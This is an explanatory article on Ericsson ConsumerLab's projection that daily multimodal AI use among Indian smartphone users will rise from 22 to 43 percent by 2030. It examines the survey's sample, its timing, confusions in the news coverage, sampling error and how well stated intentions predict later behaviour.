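# Ericsson's projection that 43 percent of smartphone users in India will use multimodal AI daily by 2030

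## What the report says about India

On 26 October 2026 the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson projected that 43 percent of smartphone users in India will use multimodal AI daily by 2030, up from 22 percent today. Multimodal AI takes in or produces more than one kind of material, such as text, voice, images and video. Ericsson expects the global share to rise from 10 percent to 30 percent over the same period. The figures come from *An agentic life*, a report by the company's consumer research unit, ConsumerLab, which surveyed more than 43,000 smartphone users in 27 markets.

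Ericsson's projection for India starts from 22 percent today, more than twice the global baseline of 10 percent. The two baselines are easy to confuse in Business Standard's *India's daily multimodal AI use to nearly double by 2030* (2026), which carries copy from the news agency Press Trust of India. The line under the headline compares India's projected level with a global estimate of 30 percent, "up from 10 per cent now", but the 22 percent appears only in the article itself. Someone who reads only the top of the page could conclude that India will go from 10 to 43 percent.

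About 22 percent of surveyed smartphone users in India use multimodal AI every day, and Ericsson expects about 43 percent to do so by 2030. Both figures exclude people without a smartphone, so neither is a share of India's population. The 22 percent figure is for "today," which means the time of the survey rather than the day of publication. For an earlier report, published in January 2026, ConsumerLab surveyed people between June and August 2025, according to Zawya's *Half of Saudi consumers would pay extra for guaranteed network performance*.

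IANS, a second Indian news agency, reported in *India to lead multimodal AI use* (2026) that "AI usage in the country" would surge by 95.45 percent. That figure is the relative increase from 22 to 43 percent in the share of smartphone users who use multimodal AI daily, not an increase in how much they use it. If each of them also used it more often, total use would grow faster. IANS then compares the 95.45 percent with the global average of 30 percent, which is a level, not a growth rate.

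### Ericsson and ConsumerLab

Ericsson makes equipment and software for mobile networks. It sells to telecom operators, such as Airtel and Jio in India, and to other businesses and the public sector. Ericsson's *Annual Report 2025* puts the year's sales at 237 billion Swedish kronor. The Networks division, which sells operators radio equipment, antennas and related software and services, brought in 64 percent of that. Cloud Software and Services, which covers the core of the network and the systems operators use to run it and bill customers, brought in 26 percent, and the enterprise business brought in 9 percent. About half of all mobile traffic outside China passes through networks that Ericsson supplied.

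India is an important market for Ericsson, but the company's accounts do not give India's exact share of sales because they group it with South East Asia and Oceania. Together they provided 12 percent of sales in 2025. In June 2025 Ericsson announced that it would produce antennas in India. Its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, names India, the United States and Japan as markets where the company wants to become a "domestic champion".

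Ekholm's letter to shareholders also ties the company's prospects to AI. He expects AI-powered devices and applications to spread widely and to need faster uplinks (which carry data from phones to the network), shorter delays and more reliable connections. He writes that this puts Ericsson "at the center of AI developments and future growth opportunities." Ericsson therefore has a commercial interest in the projection, because an operator that expects twice as many customers to send voice, pictures and video to AI services every day has a reason to buy more network equipment. That interest helps explain why Ericsson asks people about AI, but it isn't evidence against the 22 or 43 percent figures.

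ConsumerLab conducts the surveys. Ericsson's *ConsumerLab* page describes it as an "insight and foresight unit" within Ericsson Research, the company's research arm. Since 1995 it has studied what consumers think of communications products and services, including what attracts them and what puts them off. Its recent subjects include 5G at big events and extended reality, the family of technologies that includes augmented-reality glasses. The unit has published reports on 5G since 2019, and it lists "pinpointing monetization opportunities" for service providers among their aims. Its intended readers are therefore largely the operators who buy from Ericsson.

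When the Indian figures came out, Nitin Bansal, managing director of Ericsson India, said that as AI becomes more multimodal and more mobile, consumers will expect it "to work reliably across devices and wherever they are". He called India's digital foundation strong and said that high-performing networks would be important to the next phase of adoption.

### What counts as multimodal AI

The plainest way to use an AI chatbot is to type a question and read the answer. Text goes in and text comes out, so this is not multimodal. Three everyday cases show what is:

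- Someone asks a phone a question aloud in Hindi and reads the answer on the screen, or asks for a picture to go with it.
- Someone photographs an electricity bill and types a question about why it is higher than last month's. The AI system has to read the picture and the text together.
- Someone points the phone's camera at a leaking pipe and talks with the assistant about what to do, while the assistant receives live video and sound.

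Business Standard describes multimodal use as covering text, voice, images and video. *The Network for AI Experiences*, an Ericsson white paper on the same theme, describes multimodal systems as using audio, images, video and "immersive media" for both input and output. By that description, a person who types a request and gets back a video is using multimodal AI, as is one who sends a video in.

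The three cases put very different loads on a network. A spoken question is a few seconds of sound and a photograph is a single file, while a live camera view is a stream that lasts as long as the conversation. The measure of daily use counts people regardless of how much data they send, so a person who asks one spoken question each morning adds as much to the 22 percent as a person who keeps the camera running for an hour.

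### How it differs from other measures of AI use

Ericsson also reports two measures that are easily confused with daily multimodal use. One is daily AI use of any kind, which includes people who only type. The other is the use of agentic AI, which carries out tasks for a user, such as making bookings or managing a schedule. Ericsson's press release for Thailand, reproduced in newswit's *More than half of Thai smartphone users expect to use AI agents* (2026), gives all three measures for that country.

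| Share of smartphone users in Thailand | Today | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Any daily AI use | 52% | 67% |
| Daily multimodal use | 15% | 41% |
| Use of agentic AI | 5% | 52% |

The 52 percent of smartphone users in Thailand who use AI daily include the 15 percent who use multimodal AI daily, so fewer than three in ten daily AI users are daily multimodal users now. Ericsson's projection implies that this share would rise to about six in ten by 2030, while daily AI users who don't use multimodal AI daily would fall from 37 percent of smartphone users to 26 percent. Much of the growth in daily multimodal use would therefore come from people who already use AI every day, and only part of it from people new to AI.

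Agentic AI does not fit inside the other two in the same way. The Thai release calls it "a separate category", and it gives the 5 percent as people who say they use agentic AI today, with no mention of every day. A person who has an AI agent book one trip a month could count. So could a person who gives the agent its instructions entirely in typed text. This is also the measure for which Ericsson projects the steepest rise in Thailand, from the lowest of the three figures today to well above daily multimodal use in 2030. (The number 52 appears twice in the table by coincidence, once for any daily use now and once for agentic AI in 2030.)

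For India, Business Standard and IANS report only daily multimodal use, at 22 percent of smartphone users. The share who use AI daily in any form must be at least that high, and if India is at all like Thailand, it is much higher. A headline stating that 22 percent of Indian smartphone users use AI every day would be wrong.

### The other global projections

Besides the rise in daily multimodal use from 10 to 30 percent, Business Standard and the Thai release give these global figures from the October 2026 report:

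- AI super users, Ericsson's name for the heaviest consumer users of AI: about 10 percent of consumers today and 30 percent by 2030 (31 percent in the Thai release).
- The super users' share of all AI use: 35 percent today and more than 80 percent by 2030.
- Use of agentic AI: 4 percent of smartphone users today and 38 percent by 2030.
- Screen time that people expect agentic AI to save them: about one hour a day.
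- Use of AI on more than one device: three times today's level by 2030.
- The number of places where people use AI on the go: also three times today's level by 2030.
- Use of AI on an additional type of device, such as smart glasses: about 30 percent of smartphone users expect this by 2030.

### Two mix-ups in the coverage

Two of the global projections, one for daily multimodal use and one for AI super users, run from about 10 percent to about 30 percent, and both appear in the same short Business Standard article. The figures for Thailand show that these are different groups, since daily multimodal use there goes from 15 to 41 percent while super users go from 12 to 34 percent. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, but someone who asks AI one spoken question each morning is a daily multimodal user and far from one of the heaviest users of AI.

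The mix-up between daily multimodal users and super users matters because Ericsson's projection that one group will generate more than 80 percent of all AI activity by 2030 applies only to super users. The Indian figures don't show that the 43 percent of smartphone users projected to use multimodal AI daily will account for that share of AI use in India. Neither Business Standard nor IANS gives a figure for super users in the country.

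The other mix-up concerns the 38 percent figure for agentic AI. Business Standard correctly introduces it with the words "Across surveyed markets". IANS omits those words, so its article about India gives the figure only as 38 percent "of smartphone users". The Free Press Journal's *India's Daily Multimodal AI Adoption To Nearly Double To 43% By 2030*, which runs the IANS text, also puts the figure in the summary below its headline. It comes after the Indian projection and a sentence on mobile networks, again with no country or market named, so most readers would take it for an Indian figure.

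Ericsson's global average of 38 percent for agentic AI use in 2030 is a poor guide to what it expects in any one country, because its national projections vary widely. In Italy, 3 percent of smartphone users have agentic AI today, and Ericsson expects 25 percent by 2030, according to Federica Meta's *Reti mobili, il prossimo utente sarà un agente AI* (2026). Meta's article also gives an unrelated figure of 38 percent, for the share of Italians who already use AI of any kind every day. Ericsson's 2030 projection for agentic AI is 52 percent in Thailand and 63 percent in the United Arab Emirates, where the figure is 10 percent today, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson expects 63% of UAE smartphone holders to use AI agents*.

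## Who was surveyed, and when "today" was

ConsumerLab surveyed smartphone users aged 15 to 69 for the October 2026 report, according to Business Standard. TeleSemana's *Ericsson estima que 38 por ciento de los usuarios delegará tareas* (2026) reports that the sample represents about 1.7 billion smartphone users, or roughly 40,000 per respondent.

Coverage of the report names seven of the 27 markets: India, Thailand, Italy, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. ConsumerLab's 2025 survey also covered 27 markets, and Ericsson's published list of them includes all seven. Eleven of the markets on that list are in Asia and Oceania, eight in Europe, five in the Americas and three in the Gulf. None is in Africa, and India is the only one in South Asia. If the list hasn't changed, the "global" figures of 10 and 30 percent leave out Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh and many other countries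 where fewer people have a recent phone. The true share of smartphone users worldwide is then probably below 10 percent.

Neither Business Standard nor the Thai press release gives the number of respondents in each country. An even split would give India about 1,600, and Saudi Arabia had nearly that many in the 2025 survey, a little over 1,500, according to Zawya. India may well have had more, because Ericsson's *Elevating 5G with differentiated connectivity in India* puts the Indian sample in the 2024 survey at 3,000, compared with an average of about 1,440 across that year's 16 markets.

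The 2024 survey was online, according to a press release from Ericsson (2024). Neither Business Standard nor the Thai release mentions the method of the October 2026 survey, but it was probably online too, since interviewing 43,000 people face to face in 27 markets would cost much more.

The methodology note for the 2024 Indian survey gives the dates, the sample size and the types of city. It also states that the findings "statistically represent" more than 300 million consumers, but gives no quotas or weights to support this claim. Quotas fix in advance how many respondents of each age, sex or region a survey will include, and weights adjust the answers afterwards so that under-represented groups count for more. Other telecoms surveys publish more detail. Analysys Mason's *Handsets*, a consumer survey from July and August 2025, reports quotas on age, gender and geography and a minimum of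 1,000 respondents in most countries. It also names the company that helped run it, Dynata, which maintains panels of people willing to answer surveys.

### When "today" was

Neither Business Standard nor the Thai release gives the dates of the survey. The best clue is Ericsson's January 2026 report, *Winning in the market with differentiated connectivity offerings*, which uses a survey conducted from June to August 2025. That survey's sample size, age range and number of markets match those of the October report. If ConsumerLab used the same answers for both reports, the 22 percent figure for India was 14 to 17 months old when Ericsson published it.

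ConsumerLab's survey varies in size from year to year. The 2024 survey had about 23,000 respondents in 16 markets, and the 2025 survey was nearly twice as large. The simpler explanation for the match is therefore that both reports use the same survey, though Ericsson could have run two consecutive surveys with the same published dimensions, for instance by renewing the order with the same fieldwork company.

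The publication dates support the same conclusion. TeleSemana published the global figures on 17 September 2026, more than five weeks before the Indian release. ConsumerLab ran its 2024 survey in June and July and published the global report in late November. It finished the 2025 survey in August and published the following January. A survey in the summer of 2026 would have left only a few weeks for analysis, which had previously taken four months or more. A survey in the spring of 2026 would have left enough time, although the previous two were done in summer.

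*IA, entro il 2030 un italiano su quattro delegherà compiti agli agenti* (Ripoli, 2026) offers weak evidence that "today" was 2026. It reports that global daily use of AI could rise from one user in two to two in three "within three years", which only makes sense if the three years start around the article's date. The journalist may have calculated that period independently, and it is little help in dating ConsumerLab's survey.

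The date affects how fast the projected growth is. A rise of 21 percentage points by mid-2030 is a little over 4 points a year if it starts in mid-2025, and a little over 5 if it starts in mid-2026. The date also affects how current the 22 percent figure is for someone reading it in late 2026. If India was at 22 percent in mid-2025 and has risen steadily towards 43 percent since, it had already reached about 27 percent when Ericsson published the 22 percent figure.

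### Why simple reuse doesn't work

The January report has its own projection for multimodal AI, and it doesn't match the one in October.

| Global figures | Measure | "Today" | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 report | Multimodal AI adoption | 13% | 29% |
| October 2026 report | Daily multimodal AI use | 10% | 30% |

If "adoption" in January meant any use of multimodal AI, however rare, then daily users are a subset of adopters. The baselines of 10 percent daily users and 13 percent adopters fit that reading, but the 2030 figures have more daily users (30 percent) than adopters (29 percent), which is impossible if both describe the same people and the same kind of use.

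If "adoption" instead already meant daily use, the 2030 figures are close enough, but the baseline should not have changed from 13 percent to 10, because it would come from the same answers to the same question.

Rounding could account for one percentage point. Ericsson's national releases differ by about that much on other figures, such as the global share of AI super users in 2030. Telecompaper describes the 10 percent of smartphone users in the United Arab Emirates who use agentic AI as double the global average, which implies about 5 percent, while the Indian coverage gives 4. So the 30 percent may be 29. Even then, everyone who uses multimodal AI in 2030 would have to use it every day, which is hard to believe when about a quarter of current users don't, so something other than rounding must have changed between the two reports.

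ConsumerLab may have run a new survey in 2026 that asked about daily use. In that case, 13 percent used multimodal AI at all in mid-2025, and 10 percent used it daily a year later. Expectations for 2030 could have risen between the surveys as people got used to the technology. This explanation works only if the measure changed too, because otherwise the fall from 13 to 10 percent would mean that multimodal use had shrunk.

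**A different base.** About 34,000 of the respondents in 2025 were active 5G users, and the January report gives many of its results for them alone. If the 13 percent referred to 5G users and the 10 percent to everyone, the baselines would fit, provided that almost nobody without 5G used multimodal AI. The 2030 figures spoil this explanation. For 29 percent of 5G users to become 30 percent of all smartphone users, about 34 percent of the others would have to use multimodal AI in 2030. People without 5G would have to go from nearly zero to a higher level than people with it. (This calculation takes the 5G share straight from the sample, at 79 percent.)

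The January report uses IBM's definition of multimodal AI as models "capable of processing and integrating information from multiple modalities". This describes the model rather than how people use it, so someone who only types questions to a chatbot that can also read pictures would count. ConsumerLab can't have applied the definition literally, because the leading chatbots can all read pictures and, according to Ripoli, about half of smartphone users worldwide use AI daily, far more than 13 percent. It must have drawn a line somewhere between typing and using several kinds of material, and may have drawn it in a different place in October.

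A global average depends on how much weight each country gets. Qatar matters as much as India if every market counts equally, but India and China dominate if markets are weighted by their number of smartphone users. New weights would have to lower the figure for today and raise the one for 2030, which means favouring countries with little multimodal use now and steep growth ahead. Such countries may exist, but India and Thailand, at 22 and 15 percent today, are above the global baseline.

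ConsumerLab may also have kept the 2025 answers and changed how it projected them to 2030. Together with a stricter, daily measure of current use, this would explain both the lower baseline and the higher endpoint without any new interviews.

This last combination seems the best guess, mainly because the two samples match so closely, but a new survey in the first half of 2026 is nearly as plausible. Figures for a single country would help distinguish the explanations, because weighting between countries can't affect them. The January report projected that multimodal adoption in Saudi Arabia would rise from 19 to 36 percent. If an October figure for daily use there in 2030 were above 36 percent, weighting could not explain the difference.

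ConsumerLab hasn't published the survey dates, so a 2025 baseline is an inference. The two pairs of global figures also shouldn't go on one chart, because multimodal use would appear to fall by three points during 2026, which neither report supports.

### Sampling error

Any survey that questions some people instead of everyone will miss the true figure by chance. For a simple random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

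$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share that gave a certain answer and $n$ is the number of respondents. With 22 percent and an assumed 1,600 respondents in India, the margin is 2.0 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 20 and 24 percent. With 3,000 respondents, as in 2024, it would be 1.5 points. Weighting usually makes the margin somewhat wider. If it doubled the variance, which would be a lot, the margin with 1,600 respondents would be 2.9 points.

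None of this undermines the main comparison, because India's baseline is 12 points above the global one, several times any of these margins. The formula also gives a margin of 2.4 points for the 43 percent, but that number would be misleading. It covers only chance variation in whom ConsumerLab surveyed, not the much larger uncertainty about what people will do in 2030.

The formula also assumes that every smartphone user in India had the same chance of being in the sample. An online survey doesn't meet that assumption, which can cause larger errors.

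### Who the survey leaves out

The clearest evidence of whom ConsumerLab reaches in India is its 2024 survey of 3,000 people in Tier 1 to Tier 3 cities. These tiers are a common Indian ranking that runs from metropolises such as Delhi and Mumbai down to smaller cities. Ericsson described the respondents as representative of 300 million urban smartphone users. The survey did not cover villages and the smallest towns, where most Indians live.

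ConsumerLab may have widened its reach since then, but the figure of 1.7 billion suggests that it still counts only part of the population in some countries. By any ordinary count, smartphone users in China and India alone would account for nearly all of the 1.7 billion, yet the 2025 list of markets also includes the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and others. The world had more than 7.4 billion smartphone contracts at the end of 2025, according to ComCom's *Smartphone market* (2026), a page from Switzerland's telecoms regulator that draws on Ericsson's data. The number of users is well below that because many people have more than one contract.

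The Indian respondents also had better connections than the typical Indian smartphone user. In mid-2024, 60 percent of them (1,800 of 3,000) were active 5G users. At the end of 2025, India had 430 million 5G subscriptions and about 570 million 4G subscriptions, according to *India's 5G subscriptions to reach 1.1 billion by 2031*, a summary of Ericsson's June 2026 forecasts on the Indian trade site tele.net. So even after another 18 months of growth, 5G made up only 43 percent of the two combined. Subscriptions and active users aren't quite the same thing, but the gap is wide. It matters for this measure because people with 5G tend to have newer phones and faster uplinks, which make it easier to send photographs and live video to an AI service.

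An online survey narrows the group further, because people have to be comfortable enough online to find it and fill it in, often for a small reward. Quotas only partly correct for this. A survey can include the right number of 60-year-old women from smaller cities, but those who answer online questionnaires are probably keener on new apps than their neighbours.

The resulting error depends on the share of smartphone users the survey can't reach and how much their habits differ. Suppose that India has 700 million smartphone users aged 15 to 69, that the survey represents 300 million of them, and that the other 400 million are half as likely to use multimodal AI daily. The national figure would then be about 16 percent instead of 22. That 6-point error is three times the sampling margin, and surveying ten times as many people in the same cities would not reduce it.

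The error could also be smaller. People who find typing difficult, or whose language is awkward to type on a phone, have a good reason to talk to an AI assistant, and one spoken question a day counts as daily multimodal use. Villagers may therefore lag less on this measure than on AI use in general. They are unlikely to be ahead, though, because they would first have to use AI at all.

The 22 percent was not presented as covering children under 15 or people over 69, so the age limits matter less for it, though they do matter when converting it into a number of Indians.

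### From smartphone users to all Indians

Converting the two percentages into shares of all Indians aged 15 to 69 requires the size of that population and the number of smartphone users in it. India has about 1.46 billion people. Roughly a quarter are under 15 and a small share are over 69, so about 1.05 billion are in the age range. The number of smartphone users is less certain, so the table uses three assumed values.

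| Assumption | Smartphone users aged 15 to 69 | Share of all Indians that age at 22% | At 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 300 million urban users behind the 2024 survey count | 300 million | 6% | 12% |
| Two in three people use a smartphone, and all resemble the respondents | 700 million | 15% | 29% |
| Every 4G or 5G subscription is a different person with a smartphone | 1 billion | 21% | 41% |

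The first row is close to a lower limit, since it sets daily use of multimodal AI outside the surveyed cities at zero. The last row is an upper limit because many Indians have two SIM cards, some 4G subscriptions belong to basic keypad phones, and some users are younger than 15 or older than 69.

The middle row's smartphone share of two in three is the most realistic, but it is a working assumption. The row also assumes that villagers use AI as much as city dwellers. If the 400 million people whom the 2024 survey didn't represent are half as likely to be daily users, the result falls to about one Indian in ten today and one in five at the projected rate. A reasonable estimate for today is therefore 10 to 15 percent of Indians aged 15 to 69, or 110 to 155 million people.

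All three rows keep the number of smartphone users fixed, which is unrealistic for 2030. Ericsson (2026) expects more than 1.1 billion 5G subscriptions in India by the end of 2031, and the tele.net summary lists nearly 160 million 4G subscriptions by then. The total, about 1.26 billion, is a quarter more than in 2025. If smartphone use grows at a similar pace, about four in five Indians aged 15 to 69 will have a smartphone in 2030, and 43 percent of those users would be 34 percent of everyone that age.

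On these assumptions, the share of the population using multimodal AI daily would more than double, from 15 to 34 percent, while the share of smartphone users doing so would not quite double. The difference comes from people who don't have a smartphone yet but would get one by 2030. They are likely to be poorer, older or more rural than current users, and slower to take up AI. If they were half as likely as other smartphone users to use multimodal AI daily, the population share in 2030 would be about 32 percent instead of 34. This correction is much smaller than the one for villagers who already have smartphones, because there are far fewer newcomers.

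## How survey answers become a figure for 2030

ConsumerLab could measure the 22 percent by asking people what they do. The 43 percent is a figure for 2030, so ConsumerLab had to estimate it, and the word "projected" doesn't specify how.

The simplest method is to ask people what they expect to do and add up the answers. If 43 of every 100 respondents in India expect to use multimodal AI daily by 2030, the figure is 43 percent. A more careful forecaster corrects the same answers, for instance by counting only three-quarters of the people who say they definitely will and a quarter of those who say they probably will. A forecaster can also ignore expectations, measure what people do for several years in a row, and extend the trend. Ericsson takes an approach closer to this last one in its Mobility Report, a regular publication on mobile traffic, which combines measurements from live networks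 with internal forecasts.

The method determines what the 43 percent measures. Adding up respondents' expectations shows what they expected on the day they answered. That result can be accurate, within the usual sampling margin, and still be a poor guide to 2030. Treating it as a forecast assumes that the number of people who expect to use multimodal AI daily but won't roughly equals the number who don't expect to but will.

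### What the wording shows

The method is clearest in two other ConsumerLab figures, because Ericsson has worded each one both as a user expectation and as a forecast.

| Figure | Worded as users' expectation | Worded as a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI use in Thailand by 2030: 52% | "expect to be using" | "is expected to rise", "projected to grow" |
| Weekly generative AI use among Indian 5G users within five years: 67% | "expect to be using" | "are expected to use" |

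All the Thai wordings come from one press release, reproduced by newswit. The Indian figure comes from the 2024 survey and concerns generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other material on request. Ericsson's page about the Indian results presents the 67 percent as the share of users who expect to use generative AI. Ericsson's *Rising use of Generative AI Apps drives expectations on 5G performance* (2024) describes the same 67 percent as users who "are expected to use" it. If ConsumerLab had corrected the answers, the share of people who expect to do something and the share it forecasts would differ, probably by a lot. They are identical, so both of these forecasts are just the share of respondents who gave that answer.

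The global figure for agentic AI fits the same pattern. Business Standard describes the 38 percent as users who "expect to use" it by 2030, and Ripoli and Meta both use the Italian equivalent, *prevede*.

For multimodal AI the evidence is less direct, because the coverage words it only as a forecast. In Zawya's version of Ericsson's Saudi release on the January 2026 report, one in three consumers "expects to use" AI across several devices by 2030, while multimodal adoption "is forecast" to rise. TechAfrica News (2026) uses "anticipates using" for the devices and "projected" for multimodal AI. The writers may only be avoiding repetition. But the wording may also reflect a real difference, since ConsumerLab can't very well ask people whether they expect to be multimodal when few would know the word.

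ConsumerLab probably asked people how they use AI now and how they expect to use it by 2030, with options such as typing, speaking and sending pictures, and then sorted the respondents itself. Several other results in the October report fit a questionnaire that asks everything twice, once for now and once for 2030. The number of places where people use AI on the go triples, a result ConsumerLab could get by counting the places each person ticked. According to Ripoli, super users could be using AI for at least five and a half hours a day by 2030. Respondents can't say whether they will be super users, but they can guess their hours, and ConsumerLab can set a threshold.

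The 43 percent is therefore probably also a count of respondents' expectations, made after sorting their answers by some rule. It is very unlikely to be an extended trend, because that would need at least two earlier measurements of the same thing, and a line through the global baselines in the January and October reports would go down. ConsumerLab may have corrected the answers with a model, but nothing in the wording suggests this, and it doesn't seem to have done so for agentic AI.

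The 2030 horizon also slightly favours the earlier survey date, although 2030 may simply have been a convenient round year. ConsumerLab used a five-year period in 2024, and the same period would end in 2030 if the survey took place in the summer of 2025, but in 2031 if it took place in 2026.

Ericsson could settle most of this by publishing the questionnaire. Neither its announcement of the January report nor the Thai release on the October one includes the questions behind the figures for 2030. Even a minor choice, such as how to count "don't know" answers, can change the result. If 15 percent of Indian respondents answered "don't know" about 2030 and ConsumerLab left them out, 43 percent of those with an opinion would be only 37 percent of everyone it asked.

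### How well intentions predict behaviour

Economists have compared stated intentions with later purchases since at least the 1950s, mostly for cars and household appliances. F. Thomas Juster described one such experiment in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966). The US Census Bureau was then asking households whether they intended to buy a car. Juster instead asked households to rate their chance of buying one, on an eleven-step scale from "no chance, almost no chance" to "certain, practically certain", and compared both kinds of answer with what the households later bought. The ratings explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases between households as the stated intentions did.

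In surveys of buying intentions, most of the buyers had said they did not intend to buy, which bears directly on the 43 percent. A household with a one-in-five chance of buying a car will correctly answer no, but one in five such households buys one. There are so many of these households that the buyers among them can outnumber the buyers who said yes. A yes-or-no question does not distinguish them from households with no chance of buying.

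*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (2007), by Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta, found that intentions were more closely linked to purchases for existing products than for new ones, over short periods than over long ones, and for particular brands or models than for a whole category of product. The link is likely to be weaker for ConsumerLab's question on all three counts, because multimodal AI is fairly new, the period is four or five years, and the answer covers every AI service there is or will be. The paper also found that intentions predicted whether people would try a product better than they predicted its total sales. Ericsson's projection, like a measure of trial, counts people rather than volume, but it counts daily users, and forming a daily habit takes much more than trying something once.

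Other research tests whether intentions cause behaviour. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened some people's intentions, but not others', and then observed what both groups did. On average, the treatment raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Many of the experiments concerned health, such as exercise and diet, so the ratio may not be the same for AI use, but it suggests that full follow-through would be unusual.

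Follow-up studies can also overstate how well intentions predict behavior. Pierre Chandon, Vicki Morwitz and Werner Reinartz (2005), in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, compared people who had been surveyed with similar people who had not. The link between intentions and purchases was 58 percent stronger among those surveyed, apparently because being asked about a plan makes people more likely to stick to it. ConsumerLab surveyed only a tiny fraction of India's smartphone users, so any such effect would not extend to the rest.

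### Why new products are harder

People asked about AI in 2030 have to imagine the product first, unlike people who say they will buy another car next year, who know what a car costs and what they would use it for. Respondents may therefore imagine very different things. Jasmeet Sethi, the head of ConsumerLab, acknowledged something like this in Ericsson's *Rising use of Generative AI Apps boosts consumer interest in differentiated connectivity* (2024), where he linked users' rising demands on networks to their "expectations for AI apps' future capabilities".

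More than one in five respondents in India already used multimodal AI daily, and many of the others must have seen someone talk to an AI assistant or photograph something for it. For every current daily user, about one more person expects to become one. For agentic AI, more than eight people worldwide expect to start for every one who uses it today, and most of them are guessing about something they have never tried. The 43 percent for India should therefore be a better guide to 2030 than the 38 percent for agentic AI.

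Survey answers can overstate or understate future use. Respondents may overstate it because they picture the moments when speaking to an AI system or showing it a photograph would be useful, and forget how easily a daily habit lapses, what the service costs, or how awkward it is to talk to a phone on a crowded train. The enthusiasm of people who answer online surveys also pushes estimates up, and people in some countries answer such questions more optimistically than people in others.

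On the other hand, many people take up technology they never planned to use. If a phone maker puts a voice assistant behind the main button, or a messaging app starts answering spoken questions, someone who had no expectations about AI can become a daily user without changing their habits. A single spoken question a day is enough to count, so this could happen to a lot of people in a short time. Someone who sees no use for multimodal AI in 2025 may also see one when their friends and relatives send each other AI-made videos.

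### How far the 43 percent moves

If the 43 percent is simply the share of smartphone users in India who expect to use multimodal AI daily in 2030, and everyone who uses it daily today expects to continue, then out of every 100 users, 22 are current daily users, 21 expect to start, and 57 don't expect to be daily users in 2030. The actual figure for 2030 will depend on what share of each group uses it daily then.

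| Case | Of the 22 current users | Of the 21 who expect to start | Of the 57 others | Total in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak follow-through | 80% | 30% | 5% | 27% |
| Moderate follow-through | 90% | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| Rapid spread | 95% | 70% | 30% | 53% |

These rates are assumptions chosen to be plausible. In the moderate case, about 20 current users continue, 10 or 11 of those who expected to start do so, and nearly 6 of the others also start. Reaching 43 percent with the same rates for the first two groups would require more than one in five of the others to become daily users without having expected to.

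The others affect the total most because they are the largest group. Raising their rate by 10 percentage points adds 5.7 points to the total, while the same change among those who expect to start adds only 2.1. Juster made the same point about car buyers. If ConsumerLab asked a yes-or-no question, the answers provide the least information about the others.

The economist Charles Manski worked out the limits of such data in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1990). He made an assumption very favourable to surveys: everyone knows their own chance of doing something and answers yes if it is above one half. Even then, a person who says yes may have a chance anywhere from 50 to 100 percent, and a person who says no anywhere from 0 to 50. If 43 percent say yes, the share $P$ that eventually does it can lie anywhere in the range

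$$0.5 \times 0.43 \;\le\; P \;\le\; 0.43 + 0.5 \times 0.57$$

which is from 21.5 to 71.5 percent. The bottom of this range is almost exactly where India is now.

The extremes are unrealistic. The lower one would require half of today's daily users to stop and nobody who answered no to start. If 90 percent of current users continue, the lower limit rises to about 30 percent. The range is still about 40 points wide, and it assumes that nobody is too optimistic. Asking people for their chances out of ten, as Juster did, would narrow it a lot.

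If AI services stay roughly as they are, something like the moderate case seems most likely, because usually only some of the people who say they will do something go on to do it, and 2030 is years away. But AI services have changed considerably over every recent four-year period, so a result well above 43 percent is entirely possible.

### ConsumerLab's earlier forecasts

ConsumerLab has been publishing expectations like these for years, and some of the dates have passed.

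| What ConsumerLab published | Year | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of smartphone owners think smartphones will be a thing of the past within five years | 2015 | 2020 | Clearly wrong |
| About half of smartphone users think everyone will be wearing augmented-reality glasses | 2019 | 2025 | Clearly wrong |
| One in five smartphone users could use more than 200 gigabytes a month on a 5G phone | 2019 | 2025 | Almost certainly far too high |
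| Weekly generative AI users worldwide will grow 2.5-fold in five years | 2024 | 2029 | Growing fast so far |
| 67 percent of Indian 5G users will use generative AI weekly within five years | 2024 | 2029 | Too early to tell |

The expectation about smartphones, which covered the next five years, appeared in *10 Hot Consumer Trends 2016*, which ConsumerLab published in December 2015. The respondents thought that AI would let them interact with objects and services without a screen. Five years after that period ended, the world had 7.47 billion smartphone subscriptions, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*.

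Both 2019 figures are from *5G consumer potential*, for which ConsumerLab surveyed 35,000 smartphone users in 22 countries. Augmented-reality glasses add digital pictures or text to what the wearer sees. In a June 2026 article, Ericsson (2026) still described the technology as "emerging" as an everyday companion, and wrote that such devices usually rely on a wireless link to a smartphone or a separate computing unit. The expectation persists in the October 2026 report, in which some respondents expect to use AI on additional devices, with smart glasses as the leading example.

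These two misses count only partly against the 43 percent. ConsumerLab asked people what the world would be like, and someone can believe that everybody will soon wear AR glasses without planning to buy a pair. A question about people's own daily habits should produce better answers. ConsumerLab also presented both results as what consumers believed. But newspapers and operators may not keep the distinction between belief and forecast, and Ericsson's own wording has since blurred it, as with the 67 percent.

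The forecast of data use is a closer parallel, because ConsumerLab must have converted people's expectations into a quantity. Hardly anyone knows how many gigabytes they use, let alone how many they will use in six years. ConsumerLab said its sample represented almost one billion people. If one in five of them used 200 gigabytes a month, together they would use about 40 billion gigabytes. IEEE Techblog, citing Ericsson's figures, reports that all mobile data traffic in 2025, excluding home broadband over mobile networks, came to 146 billion gigabytes a month. Under 3 percent of the world's smartphone subscriptions would have had to produce more than a quarter of that traffic. That isn't strictly impossible, and ConsumerLab wrote only that use "could" reach this level, but the average smartphone used 22 gigabytes a month.

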